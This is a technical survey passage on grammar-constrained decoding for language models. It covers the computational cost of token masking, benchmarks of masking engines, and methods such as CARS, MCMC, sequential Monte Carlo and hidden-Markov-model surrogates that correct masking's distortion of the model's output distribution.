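Recognition takes the least computation when a finite automaton describes the constraint. The automaton's state contains everything about the prefix that matters, so an engine can compute one mask per state in advance. Each step is then a table lookup, however long the text is. With 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the table takes about 16 megabytes.

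The table can become very large if the constraint is given as a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same character and accepts a text if any path ends in an accepting state. The standard way to make it deterministic creates a new state for every set of old states that can occur together, which can mean up to 2^q new states for q old ones. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states to recognize the bit strings whose 20th bit from the end is a 1, because it can start a new path at each 1 and check that exactly 19 more bits follow. A deterministic automaton needs 2^20 states, or about a million, because its state has to record the last 20 bits.

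This exponential growth comes from the table method, and an engine can avoid it by tracking the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. A token is permitted if at least one of those states permits it, so the engine stores one mask per state of that automaton and takes the union of the masks for the states in the set. Updating the set takes about q² operations per character, according to *Fine-Grained Complexity of Analyzing Compressed Data* (Abboud, Backurs and colleagues, 2018). With 1,000 states, that is a million operations on single bits, or roughly 16,000 on 64-bit words.

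### Context-free grammars

JSON and most programming languages have deterministic context-free grammars, so the parser has only one possible move at each point. *A Linear-time Simulation of Deterministic d-Limited Automata* (2023) notes that recognition then takes time proportional to the text's length.

For these grammars, even the checks that depend on the stack can be done in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that the stacks permitting any one token form a regular language. The parser's moves depend only on the top of the stack, so a finite automaton can simulate their effect. Li and colleagues merge the automata for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and ends in a state with a precomputed mask. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, the preparation averaged 28 seconds per JSON schema, but took 78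 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL.

General context-free grammars can be ambiguous, so a parser may have to track many partial readings of the same prefix. Earley's algorithm, a standard method, keeps them all. According to *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, the work for the t-th symbol grows as t² in the worst case, as t if the ambiguity is bounded, and not at all for deterministic grammars. The worst-case total for n symbols is thus on the order of n³. In 1975, Leslie Valiant reduced this to the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices, which is now below n^2.38. His method is too slow in practice because the fastest matrix multiplication algorithms have huge constant factors.

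Lee, in *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication*, proved a converse. The product of two m × m matrices X and Y of zeros and ones has a 1 in row i and column j if, for some k, both X(i,k) and Y(k,j) are 1. Lee turns this into a parsing problem by splitting each index into a high part and a low part, like the tens and units of a number. The text is a fixed string of about 3 · m^(1/3) different symbols in three equal stretches, and all the information about the matrices is in the grammar:

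- For each 1 at X(i,k), a grammar symbol labelled with the high parts of i and k can produce the piece of text from position low(i) in the first stretch to position low(k) in the second.
- For each 1 at Y(k,j), a symbol labelled with the high parts of k and j can produce the piece from just after position low(k) in the second stretch to position low(j) in the third.
- A product symbol labelled with the high parts of i and j can produce an X-piece followed by a Y-piece if their labels agree on the high part of k.

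The two pieces join without a gap or overlap only if they also have the same low part of k. The product symbol therefore produces the piece from low(i) to low(j) exactly when the matrix product has a 1 at (i,j). Querying the parser once per entry gives the whole product. For m = 1,000, the text has 36 symbols and the grammar has up to about three million rules.

The grammar's size g is about m² and the text's length n is about m^(1/3), so a parser that runs in time g · n^(3−ε) would multiply matrices in time m^(3−ε/3). Lee concludes that a practical parser much faster than n³ would give a practical, fast way to multiply matrices, which people have sought for decades with little success.

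Two assumptions limit what this result implies for masking. The parser's running time must grow only linearly with the size of the grammar, and the parser must report in constant time whether a given symbol produces a given piece of the text. An engine that only computes masks need not provide this information. The proof also uses a huge grammar and a short text, whereas code generation involves a fixed grammar and a long text.

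*If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser* (2015) avoids both limitations because its grammar is fixed and the task is only to decide whether the text is valid. The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to find a group of people who are all friends with each other. The text encodes all such groups of size k, and the grammar tests whether three of them combine into a group of size 3k. A much faster recogniser would therefore find large groups faster than any known algorithm.

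Abboud and colleagues show that if the current clique algorithms are essentially optimal, no recogniser for general context-free grammars runs in time n^(ω−ε) for any ε above zero, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, and no "combinatorial" recogniser, roughly one that avoids the impractical matrix algorithms, runs in time n^(3−ε). An exact masking engine can also be used to recognise texts, so the same bounds apply to its total work. The assumption about clique algorithms, known as the clique conjecture, remains unproved. It concerns the exact exponent in the time needed to find groups of a fixed size, so the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis doesn't by itself refute it.

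A masking engine also solves a harder problem than an ordinary recogniser, because it has to decide after every prefix whether to permit the end marker. Lee cites a lower bound from 1969 and 1986 of about n²/log n total steps for this online version of recognition. The bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies to Turing machines, which can't jump directly to any place in memory as ordinary computers can. The best known online algorithm is far from this bound. *Hardness of Dynamic Tree Edit Distance and Friends* (2025) reports that Dudek and Gawrychowski reduced online parsing to multiplying a fixed matrix by vectors that arrive one at a time. *The NFA Acceptance Hypothesis* (2023) gives a best known time only slightly below n³ for that multiplication problem.

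### The engine-independent bound of March 2026

*Attention Meets Reachability* presents a lower bound of t² work for the t-th token, and n³ for all n tokens, that does not depend on a conjecture or a particular engine. It applies to engines that compute exact masks and preserve all parses, meaning that someone can list, in time proportional to the list's length, every possible way of splitting the text into grammatical parts.

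The grammar in the proof has the rules S → SS, S → a and S → b, plus a rule for the empty text. Any stretch of two or more characters can be split at any point inside it. The t-th character adds t(t − 1)/2 new splits, so the 500th adds 124,750 and brings the total to about 20.8 million.

But this grammar generates every string of a's and b's, so its exact mask permits everything. The paper shows that an equivalent grammar, with the rules S → aS, S → bS and S → nothing, needs only constant work per character. The bound therefore measures the work needed to preserve parses, and a user who only wants valid text doesn't need to preserve them.

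The proof also has a gap, because it assumes the engine must write each new split into memory. For this grammar, the possible splits depend only on the length of the text, so an engine could store just the number t and, when asked, list all the splits in time proportional to their number. Such an engine meets the paper's definitions with constant work per token. The t² bound still holds for engines that store every split explicitly.

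The paper proves that grammars for the same language always give the same masks, so rewriting a grammar without changing its language can make decoding faster and leave the output the same. No algorithm can find all such simplifications, because it is undecidable whether a context-free grammar generates every string.

### When no exact test is practical

If an exact completability test is fast, writing a valid text is also fast, since one can keep adding tokens that pass the test until the text is complete. So if finding a valid text is NP-hard, testing completability is NP-hard too.

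The knapsack constraint of Botta and colleagues shows why. With the numbers 14, 23, 31, 42 and 58 and the target 96, an exact mask has to forbid 1 as the first bit, because no selection from the last four numbers adds up to the remaining 82. Finding this out requires solving a smaller knapsack problem. A mask that takes less computation might check only that the sum so far is at most 96 and that the remaining numbers are together large enough to reach it. This mask would permit the 1, after which no choice of the remaining bits gives a sum of 96.

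For some constraints, no exact test exists. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) restates the known result that a program can recognise any context-sensitive language, a class defined by grammars more powerful than context-free ones, with memory proportional to the square of the text's length. Yet no program can decide for every such grammar and prefix whether a valid completion exists. This is also undecidable when a text must satisfy two context-free grammars at once. A length limit makes both problems decidable, because a program can try every completion, but the number of completions grows exponentially with the limit.

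An approximate mask can be too generous or too strict. A generous mask permits some tokens that lead to dead ends. It excludes no valid texts, but the procedure may have to backtrack or start again, and the result needs a final check. A strict mask permits a token only if a completion is known, so every finished output is valid, but some valid texts become impossible to generate. The methods that overestimate the remaining length are strict. SynCode, which checks only the first two terminals of each token, is generous, and Li and colleagues note that it lets some invalid tokens through.

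Kato and Tarashima report that methods for generating code that must compile no longer use full masks. Instead, they draw candidate tokens and test them one at a time, which is fast when the model's most likely token usually passes and slow when it doesn't.

### Whether parsing or the model takes longer

When a current engine generates JSON, running the model takes most of the time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured generation with and without a JSON constraint on vLLM 0.23, a widely used program for running models. The constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, although the experimenters had predicted that it would at least halve the speed. With eight texts generated at a time, Qwen3-8B slowed from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063. One reason for the small slowdown is that the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the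 model, so a mask that is ready before the model finishes adds almost no delay.

Computing masks takes much longer for programming languages. Li and colleagues timed this on a single processor thread with the Llama 3 vocabulary. PSC is their own method.

| Engine | Java, milliseconds per token | JSON with a schema, milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 26 |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 8.6 |
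| LLGuidance | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| PSC | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Kato and Tarashima measured about 20 milliseconds per token for unconstrained generation with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. At that speed, XGrammar's Java masks would take about 15 times as long as the model, and LLGuidance's would take less than a tenth of the model's time.

An engine's speed can vary greatly with the grammar. Kato and Tarashima found that XGrammar added less than a millisecond per token with its built-in JSON grammar. Collura and colleagues left XGrammar out of their SQL experiment because it took up to 20 seconds per token. XGrammar stores whether each token is allowed when that doesn't depend on the stack, so it is fast when few tokens require checking the stack. *XGrammar-2* (2026) notes that the original engine has to compile each grammar in advance, which is a problem when each request brings a new grammar.

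With PSC, too, preparation can take more time than it saves. Li and colleagues estimate that, with the smallest models, preparing a new JSON schema saves time overall compared with LLGuidance only after 20 to 40 seconds of generation. For SQL with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it does so only after 47 minutes.

Masking takes a larger share of generation time when texts are generated in batches. A graphics processor can advance many texts together in little more time than one, but each text has its own parser state and needs its own mask. For 64 Java programs, LLGuidance would need about 87 milliseconds of processor time per step, so computing the masks on a single thread would take longer than running the model. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reduces this work by merging tokens that the grammar treats alike. On complex grammars, this cut the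 overhead of a leading engine by a factor of 9 to 45. In some batched tasks where that engine alone timed out, constrained generation with merged tokens took 1.2 to 2 times as long as unconstrained generation.

Speed comparisons also assume that the engines compute the right masks, which they don't always do. Li and colleagues ran five engines on 1,000 existing SQL queries that a standard parser accepts. Four accepted at least 97%, but Formatron accepted only 67%, apparently because it rejected queries that rename a column. A model using Formatron would still write valid SQL but could not write many ordinary queries.

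## Keeping the model's own distribution under a constraint

Even a mask that permits exactly the right tokens changes how often the model writes each valid text. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-bit strings. The model generates each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. All 17 are equally likely under the model, so each has conditional probability 1/17. Masking permits both values of the first bit and leaves them equally likely, but after a 0 it permits only zeros, so the masked model outputs 00000 half the time.

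Masking goes wrong at the first bit. V(1) is 1, because every string that begins with 1 is valid. V(0) is only 1/16, because the model would have to write four more zeros by chance. Weighting the first bit by V gives 0 the correct probability, (1/2 · 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking in effect treats every V above zero as 1. With 20 bits and the same kind of rule, masking would still output the all-zeros string half the time, although the string's conditional probability is about 1 in 524,000.

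Each masked step divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their total, Z. Let w(x) be the product of the Z's along a valid text x. Masking writes x with probability p(x)/w(x), whereas the conditional distribution gives it p(x)/p, so the conditional probability is w(x)/p times the masked one. In the example, w is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other valid strings. Its average over masked outputs is 1/2 · 1/16 + 1/2 · 1 = 17/32, which is p. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) shows that this average equals p in general.

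A full mask gives w with no extra computation, and w is enough to compare two finished texts. But a procedure that has written only one text has nothing to compare it with, so correcting the distribution requires either generating more texts or estimating V more accurately.

### Estimating V from earlier attempts

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave the problem its name and proposed a method called ASAp. It begins with an estimate of 1 for the V of every prefix and then repeats three steps:

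1. It writes a text with masking, but multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the current estimate for the resulting prefix.
2. It sets the estimate to zero for every token that the masks ruled out along the way.
3. It recomputes the estimate for each prefix of the text as the average over the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.

In the five-bit example, ASAp's estimates don't change when it writes a string that begins with 1, because the masks exclude nothing. Once it has written 00000, its estimate of V(0) is 1/16 and all later outputs follow the conditional distribution. The first output is 00000 with probability 50%, the second with 28% and the tenth with 6.0%, compared with a target of 5.9%.

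ASAp's outputs are always valid, but their distribution is correct only in the limit. Convergence can be slow because, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, the method can account for an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length.

Partial information can also make the output worse than plain masking. Suppose V(0) and V(1) are both 1/16, and ASAp has so far explored only texts that begin with 0. It has lowered its estimate of V(0) to 1/16 but left its estimate of V(1) at 1, so it begins the next text with 1 with probability 16/17, although the correct probability is 1/2. Özgü and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars, with a limit of 100 samples per grammar. It came closer to the conditional distribution than plain masking on only three grammars, and took 16.6 seconds per text, compared with 3.0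 for plain masking.

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), from Parys and colleagues, uses the same kind of estimates but doesn't mask. Let u(prefix) be the current estimate, which starts at 1 and never falls below V. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. CARS draws a whole text, giving each next token the probability p(token | prefix) · u(prefix + token) / u(prefix).
2. It returns the text if it is valid and discards it otherwise.
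3. In both cases it computes the masks along the text up to the first error, sets u to zero for every token they rule out, and updates the averages.

The formula in step 1 is the rule for exact sampling with u in place of V. As before, the factors cancel along the text, so CARS draws each valid text x with probability p(x)/u(empty prefix). Since the divisor is the same for every valid text, CARS preserves the model's relative probabilities exactly, however uneven the estimates are. In the case where only one side has been explored, CARS also starts the text with a 1 in 16 out of 17 draws, but it discards 15/16 of those texts, which restores even odds.

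An attempt succeeds with probability p/u(empty prefix). This equals p at the start, as in ordinary rejection sampling, and would reach 1 if u equalled V everywhere. Parys and colleagues prove that this probability never falls, so CARS needs at most 1/p attempts on average for each valid text. They also prove that, on average, later attempts lower u(empty prefix) by no more than earlier ones. To save memory, a user can stop updating the estimates at any point and still get exact samples.

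The masks rule out far more than the error that occurred. Parys and colleagues give an example with sums such as 1+0+1, in which the model writes the invalid text "0++". An older adaptive method would rule out only texts that begin this way, which have probability 0.09. CARS also rules out every other invalid token at the first three positions, which raises the total probability ruled out to about 0.64. With CARS, the next attempt is then almost three times as likely to succeed as the first, compared with 1.1 times for the older method.

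In tests that produced 4,000 valid texts on several kinds of task, running the model took about 76% of the time, checking the constraint about 18%, updating the estimates 4%, and logging and other overhead 2%. Memory is a bigger concern, because CARS stores values for the whole vocabulary at every prefix it has visited. The median run used 431 megabytes, but one planning task used 285 gigabytes.

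### Walking from one valid text to another

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk designed so that, in the long run, it visits each state as often as a target distribution requires. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* applies it to valid texts:

1. Write a first text with masking.
2. Choose a position in the current text, keep everything before it, and write a new ending with masking.
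3. Replace the current text with the new one with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the current text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of k times, and return the text that is then current.

The probability in step 3 is the smaller of 1 and

p(new) · q(old | new) / (p(old) · q(new | old))

where q(new | old) is the chance that step 2 turns the old text into the new one. The acceptance probability p, which nobody knows, would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

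In the restart version, step 2 always rewrites the whole text, and the ratio simplifies to w(new)/w(old). For the five-bit strings, a walk at 00000 moves to a string that begins with 1 half the time. From a string that begins with 1, the walk proposes 00000 half the time but accepts only 1/16 of those proposals. Moves into and out of 00000 balance when its probability is 1/17. If that probability starts at 50%, it falls to 27% after one step, 6.9% after five and 5.9% after ten.

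The paper proves that every output is valid and that the total variation distance from the conditional distribution never increases and tends to zero, provided step 2 sometimes rewrites the whole text. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

The weights give a convergence rate for the restart version. No weight exceeds 1, so masking produces each valid text with at least p times its probability under the conditional distribution. By a standard argument about such walks, the distance from the conditional distribution after k steps is then at most (1 − p)^k, which is also the chance that k rejection draws all fail. For p = 0.004, this bound falls below 1% after about 1,150 steps, while the paper's experiments used at most ten.

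The walk may converge much sooner than this. If no weight exceeds 10p, the bound improves to 0.9^k, and 44 steps are enough. But users can't observe the largest weight directly, because the texts with the largest weights are the ones that masking produces too rarely.

### Growing many texts at once

Another way to use the weights is to write M texts with masking and return one of them with probability proportional to w. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with two-letter texts, of which only "aa" and "ba" are valid. The model writes "a" first 90% of the time, but then follows it with another "a" 1% of the time. After a "b", it writes "a" 99% of the time. The conditional distribution gives "aa" a probability of 8.3%, but masking gives it 90%. The weights are 0.01 for "aa" and 0.99 for "ba", which would correct the difference exactly if 90% of the M texts were "aa" and 10% were "ba". With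 M = 10, however, all ten texts are "aa" about 35% of the time, and the procedure returns "aa" 39% of the time overall.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the texts are still unfinished. Its partial texts are called particles.

1. Start with M empty prefixes, each with weight 1.
2. Extend each prefix by one masked token and multiply its weight by that step's Z.
3. If a few prefixes have most of the weight, draw M new ones from the current set in proportion to weight, and give them equal weights. This drops unpromising prefixes and copies better ones.
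4. When all the texts are finished, return one with probability proportional to its weight.

The procedure uses the effective sample size to decide when to redraw. This is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals M when all weights are equal and 1 when a single prefix has all the weight. The output distribution approaches the conditional distribution as M grows, but only approximates it for a fixed M.

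Computing Z for step 2 normally requires a full mask, which is slow if the constraint is an arbitrary program that tests one token at a time. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) avoids the mask. It draws a token from the model's distribution and tests it. If the token fails, AWRS removes it from the pool and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the same distribution as a token drawn with the mask.

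To estimate Z, AWRS puts the accepted token back and continues until a second token passes. The estimate is

(1 − r) / (n + 1)

where r is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures in both rounds. Take a vocabulary of one valid token with probability 0.8 and one invalid token with probability 0.2. The estimate is 1 with probability 0.64, 0.5 with probability 0.16, and 0.4 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.8, the true Z. Individual estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo still converges if they are right on average.

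AWRS usually tested only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per text without estimating Z, compared with 6.9 seconds for testing the whole vocabulary. Specialised grammar engines would narrow this gap considerably, but they can't handle arbitrary programs.

Sequential Monte Carlo also works with other ways of proposing text. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) sample a text from the model without the constraint and build a simpler distribution around it that treats token positions as independent. They condition this distribution exactly on the constraint, draw valid texts from it, and reweight them by the model's probabilities. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, proposals that account for future tokens reduced the number of particles needed.

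### Steps and particles that nobody can count in advance

CARS is exact after a finite but random number of attempts. ASAp, MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo are exact only in the limit, and the user has to choose a number of samples, steps or particles without knowing how many are enough.

It can be hard to notice that a number is too small. Suppose a model begins only one text in a million with 1, and all of those texts are valid. After a 0, each further bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text is valid only if the next 40 bits are all 0. The probability V(0) that a text beginning with 0 is valid is then 2^−40, or about 10^−12, so almost all valid texts that the model writes on its own begin with 1.

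Masking produces a text that begins with 1 only once in a million tries. A ten-step walk will therefore almost certainly propose the all-zeros text at every step and appear to have converged. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles will almost certainly produce ten copies of that text with equal weights, which gives an effective sample size of 10, the maximum. Both methods return the wrong kind of text nearly every time, and doubling the number of steps or particles would not visibly change the results.

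CARS handles this example well. Each failed attempt extends the known run of forced zeros by two on average, so after about ten failures the remaining probability of starting with 0 is as small as that of starting with 1. Where CARS struggles, the user sees many failures and no output, which is inconvenient but not misleading.

### Measured costs and accuracy

Parys and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table counts whole texts generated, including each MCMC step and each particle as one.

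| Method | Database queries: texts per query | Database queries: correct | Texts for 100 different molecules | Texts for 100 valid XML files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% | 793 | over 2,000 |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% | 183 | 440 |
| Masking | 1 | 52.5% | 100 | 100 |
| MCMC, ten steps | 10 | 56.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AWRS, ten particles | 10 | 56.7% | 1,000 | too large to run |

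CARS accepted about 90% of its attempts on database queries and 23% on XML files. Its advantage depends partly on generating many texts from the same prompt, since its estimates for one prompt can't be reused for another. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, CARS rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts and took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as their method to return its first valid text. Their method trains a small model to estimate V and is not guaranteed to converge.

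When the prompt for SQLite test files included the grammar, CARS did not produce 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts, while a simpler variant that rules out only invalid first tokens did so in about 1,560 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because CARS rules out those tokens too and so should be at least as likely to succeed on each attempt.

On the database queries, CARS had a measured KL divergence 3.2 times lower than masking and about half that of MCMC and AWRS. The earlier MCMC paper reports that, on 36 small tasks, ten restart steps reduced the divergence by a factor of about 5 relative to masking and 8.7 relative to ASAp. Both papers compare the outputs with the model's unconditioned distribution, which adds ln(1/p) to every method's figure, so these factors are not ratios of distances to the conditional distribution. Small sample sizes add further error, so even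 CARS, whose true divergence from the conditional distribution is zero, has a positive score.

Lipkin and colleagues measured how much sequential Monte Carlo with AWRS improves on masking. They used five particles and versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Unconstrained | Masking | Five particles | Seconds, masking | Seconds, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
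| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| JSON with a schema | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Pattern matching | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The last two tasks have exact tests of whether a prefix can still be completed, and using particles did not improve the results on them. On the JSON task, the score is the share of documents that fit the schema, and the prefix test misses some violations. Much of the improvement on that task comes from dropping texts that could no longer be completed to fit the schema, so it isn't evidence that the output follows the conditional distribution more closely.

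### Why ordinary tasks are easier than the worst case

The proof that conditional sampling is NP-hard applies to all of these methods. In Pachet and Roy's model with a softmax, only texts with a satisfying assignment are likely to reach the required length, but masking permits every assignment. An assignment's failure shows up only afterwards, as a low weight. MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo therefore effectively guess assignments at random, and CARS rules out roughly one failed assignment per attempt.

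CARS can also perform poorly on very simple rules. Parys and colleagues give the example of requiring a specific token at position 20. Each failure then rules out only texts with the same first 19 tokens, which are usually a tiny fraction of the total. The same problem arises when a sentence must end with the word "dog", a constraint that Ahmed and colleagues mention. Masking would leave the rest of the sentence unchanged and force the last word to be "dog", whether or not it fits.

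Grammars for code and data are easier because most errors show up immediately and the same errors recur in many texts. In one program-writing task, the model began with "(set" 28% of the time and with "(check" 8% of the time, though neither could begin a solution. The grammar allowed only one of 128,256 tokens there, so CARS ruled out all the others after a single check. In the molecule and program-writing tasks, the grammar usually permitted 1 to 20 tokens. On such tightly constrained problems, CARS needed 3.3 to 7 times fewer attempts than the older adaptive method.

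It also helps if the model already tends to follow the rule. Z is then close to 1 at most steps, so AWRS tests few tokens and the weights stay nearly even. But when a rule required SQLite test files to contain an unusual timeout command and the prompt had no relevant example, CARS accepted fewer than 0.1% of 2,000 attempts, and rejection sampling accepted none.

### When the distortion matters

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on many random mutations of a set of example files. If masking makes the model write the same few kinds of file too often, the fuzzer executes less of the program. Parys and colleagues gave a fuzzer 100 XML files from each method and let it run for an hour. It executed about 7,980 lines of the XML library with the files from CARS, compared with 7,120 for masking and 7,960 for MCMC. When the prompt included the grammar, it executed about 7,840 lines for masking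 and 8,030 for CARS, a difference within the experimental error.

A set of examples closer to the conditional distribution isn't always better for fuzzing. In the MCMC paper's SQLite experiment, the restart version was closer to that distribution than the version that rewrites texts mainly where the model is uncertain, but it reached 32.4% of the program's branches, compared with 33.7%. Masking reached 28.3%.

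The distortion can also lower quality in ways that the constraint doesn't cover. On the molecule task, 70% of the outputs from masking were chemically valid, compared with 87% for CARS, although both methods enforced the same grammar. For database queries, the share of correct answers was about five percentage points lower with masking than with the exact methods, even though each question needed only one query.

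If the constraint expresses everything the user wants, any valid text will do. Someone who only needs a string that matches a pattern gains nothing from the particles in the table above, which took almost three times as long as masking. A Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution is an extreme case, because its conditional distribution contains only one text. Ahmed and colleagues solved every puzzle in their test, but any other method that did so would also have had exactly the right distribution.

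## Models with bounded memory, where exact conditioning is cheap

CARS, MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo generate many texts because nobody can compute a language model's continuation probability V exactly in reasonable time. For a model that keeps only a small summary of the text so far, filling in one table gives V. Several systems therefore fit such a model to a language model's output and use its V in place of the language model's.

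### The backward recursion

A hidden Markov model generates text while moving among a fixed number h of hidden states. At each step it samples a new state based only on the current one, then samples a token based only on the new state. The hidden state therefore contains everything about the past that affects the rest of the text. Likewise, the state of a deterministic finite automaton contains everything about the prefix that affects whether the finished text is valid.

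Let B(t, z, s) be the chance that a text of n tokens ends up valid if, after t tokens, the model is in hidden state z and the automaton is in state s. (A shorter text fills the remaining positions with end markers.) B(n, z, s) is 1 if the automaton accepts in state s and 0 otherwise. The earlier values follow by working backwards:

B(t, z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Σ_x P(x | z′) · B(t + 1, z′, next(s, x))

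The first sum runs over hidden states and the second over tokens, and next(s, x) is the automaton's state after reading x. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses this recursion in its system, Ctrl-G.

The text doesn't reveal the hidden state, because several states can write the same token. A standard method called the forward algorithm keeps track of how likely each state is, given the prefix. If s is the automaton's state after the prefix, then

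V(prefix) = Σ_z P(z | prefix) · B(t, z, s)

One example is a model with two hidden states. The zero state always writes 0, and the coin state writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model starts in either state with probability 1/2, and before each later bit it stays in its current state with probability 3/4. A three-bit text is valid if it has an even number of ones, so the automaton needs two states, even and odd. The table gives B for all four pairs.

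| Bits left | Zero state, even | Zero state, odd | Coin state, even | Coin state, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 25/32 | 7/32 | 19/32 | 13/32 |

With one bit left, a model in the zero state writes a 1 only if it moves to the coin state and the coin gives 1, which has probability 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8. With two bits left and an even count so far, it stays in the zero state with probability 3/4 and writes 0, and the chance of a valid ending is then 7/8. Otherwise it moves to the coin state and writes either bit with equal probability. The chance of a valid ending is then 5/8 after a 0 and 3/8 after a 1, which averages to 1/2. The total chance is 3/4 · 7/8 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 25/32.

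A first bit of 1 can only come from the coin state, so V(1) = 13/32. A first bit of 0 comes from the zero state with probability 2/3, so V(0) = 2/3 · 25/32 + 1/3 · 19/32 = 23/32. The model's first bit is 1 with probability 1/4, so p = 3/4 · 23/32 + 1/4 · 13/32 = 41/64. In the conditional distribution, the first bit is 1 with probability (1/4 · 13/32) / (41/64) = 13/82, or about 16%, compared with 25% under masking.

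Listing all eight texts would be just as easy for three bits, but for 500 bits the table has about 2,000 entries, while there are 2^500 texts.

In general, computing the table takes a number of multiplications at most proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of edges in the automaton, meaning pairs of states that some token connects. With 32 tokens, 900 edges and 32,768 hidden states, that is about 3 · 10^13 multiplications, which take a graphics processor seconds. The table doesn't depend on the prefix, so it can be reused for every text written under that constraint. In the Ctrl-G measurements, the extra time per token grew in proportion to the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text.

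### Fitting a surrogate to a language model

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced the approach with a system called GeLaTo. It first draws many texts from the language model without any constraint. It then adjusts the hidden Markov model's probabilities to make those texts as likely as possible, which minimises the KL divergence between the two models. The fitted model serves as a surrogate. During generation, GeLaTo draws each next token with probability proportional to

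p(token | prefix) · V̂(prefix + token)

where p comes from the language model and V̂ is the surrogate's continuation probability. This is the rule for exact conditional sampling with V̂ in place of V. The fitting doesn't involve the constraint, so one surrogate works for every constraint.

GeLaTo's surrogate for GPT2-large had 4,096 hidden states. GeLaTo handled only keyword constraints, and its running time could double with each additional keyword. Ctrl-G handles any constraint written as a deterministic automaton and runs well on graphics processors, which made 32,768 hidden states practical. On CommonGen, a benchmark where systems must write a sentence containing three to five given words, both systems always included the words. Ctrl-G scored 31.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, compared with 29.0 for GeLaTo.

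Using V̂ matters most when the constraint concerns the end of a text. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a masking system wrote an unrelated fragment and attached the phrase to it, whereas Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Ctrl-G can also fill a gap in a story by treating the text after the gap as part of the constraint.

The rule can overcorrect if the language model already tends to satisfy the constraint, for instance because it was fine-tuned to use keywords from its prompt. The true V is then close to 1 for most tokens, but a surrogate fitted to texts written without those keywords gives much lower and more uneven values. For such models, GeLaTo uses a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token distributions, with the weight chosen by cross-validation.

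*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) extends the recursion to qualities such as non-toxicity, which no automaton describes. It replaces the automaton with a classifier that gives each token a weight and multiplies the weights. The method adds about 10% to decoding time. However, the classifier ignores word order, and the method only makes toxic text less likely.

### Exact validity, approximate distribution

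With a deterministic automaton, every finished text is valid, as with masking under a length limit, so the failure probability δ is zero even if the surrogate is a poor model of language. The procedure never chooses a token after which no valid text fits within n tokens, because V̂ is zero for any such token.

The output follows the language model's conditional distribution only to the extent that V̂ matches V. If V̂ were the same for every completable prefix, the method would reduce to masking. A surrogate that ranked prefixes wrongly could do worse than masking.

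*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that standard hidden Markov models depend too little on the prefix. A hidden Markov model made almost identical next-word predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" is much more plausible in the sentence about the coach. If the constraint required the word "season", such a model would give "coach" and "employee" nearly the same V̂, and the output would mention employees too often.

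They also prove that the mutual information between the text so far and the rest of the text is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states, or 15 bits for 32,768 states. Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so the hidden state can't even record the last token exactly.

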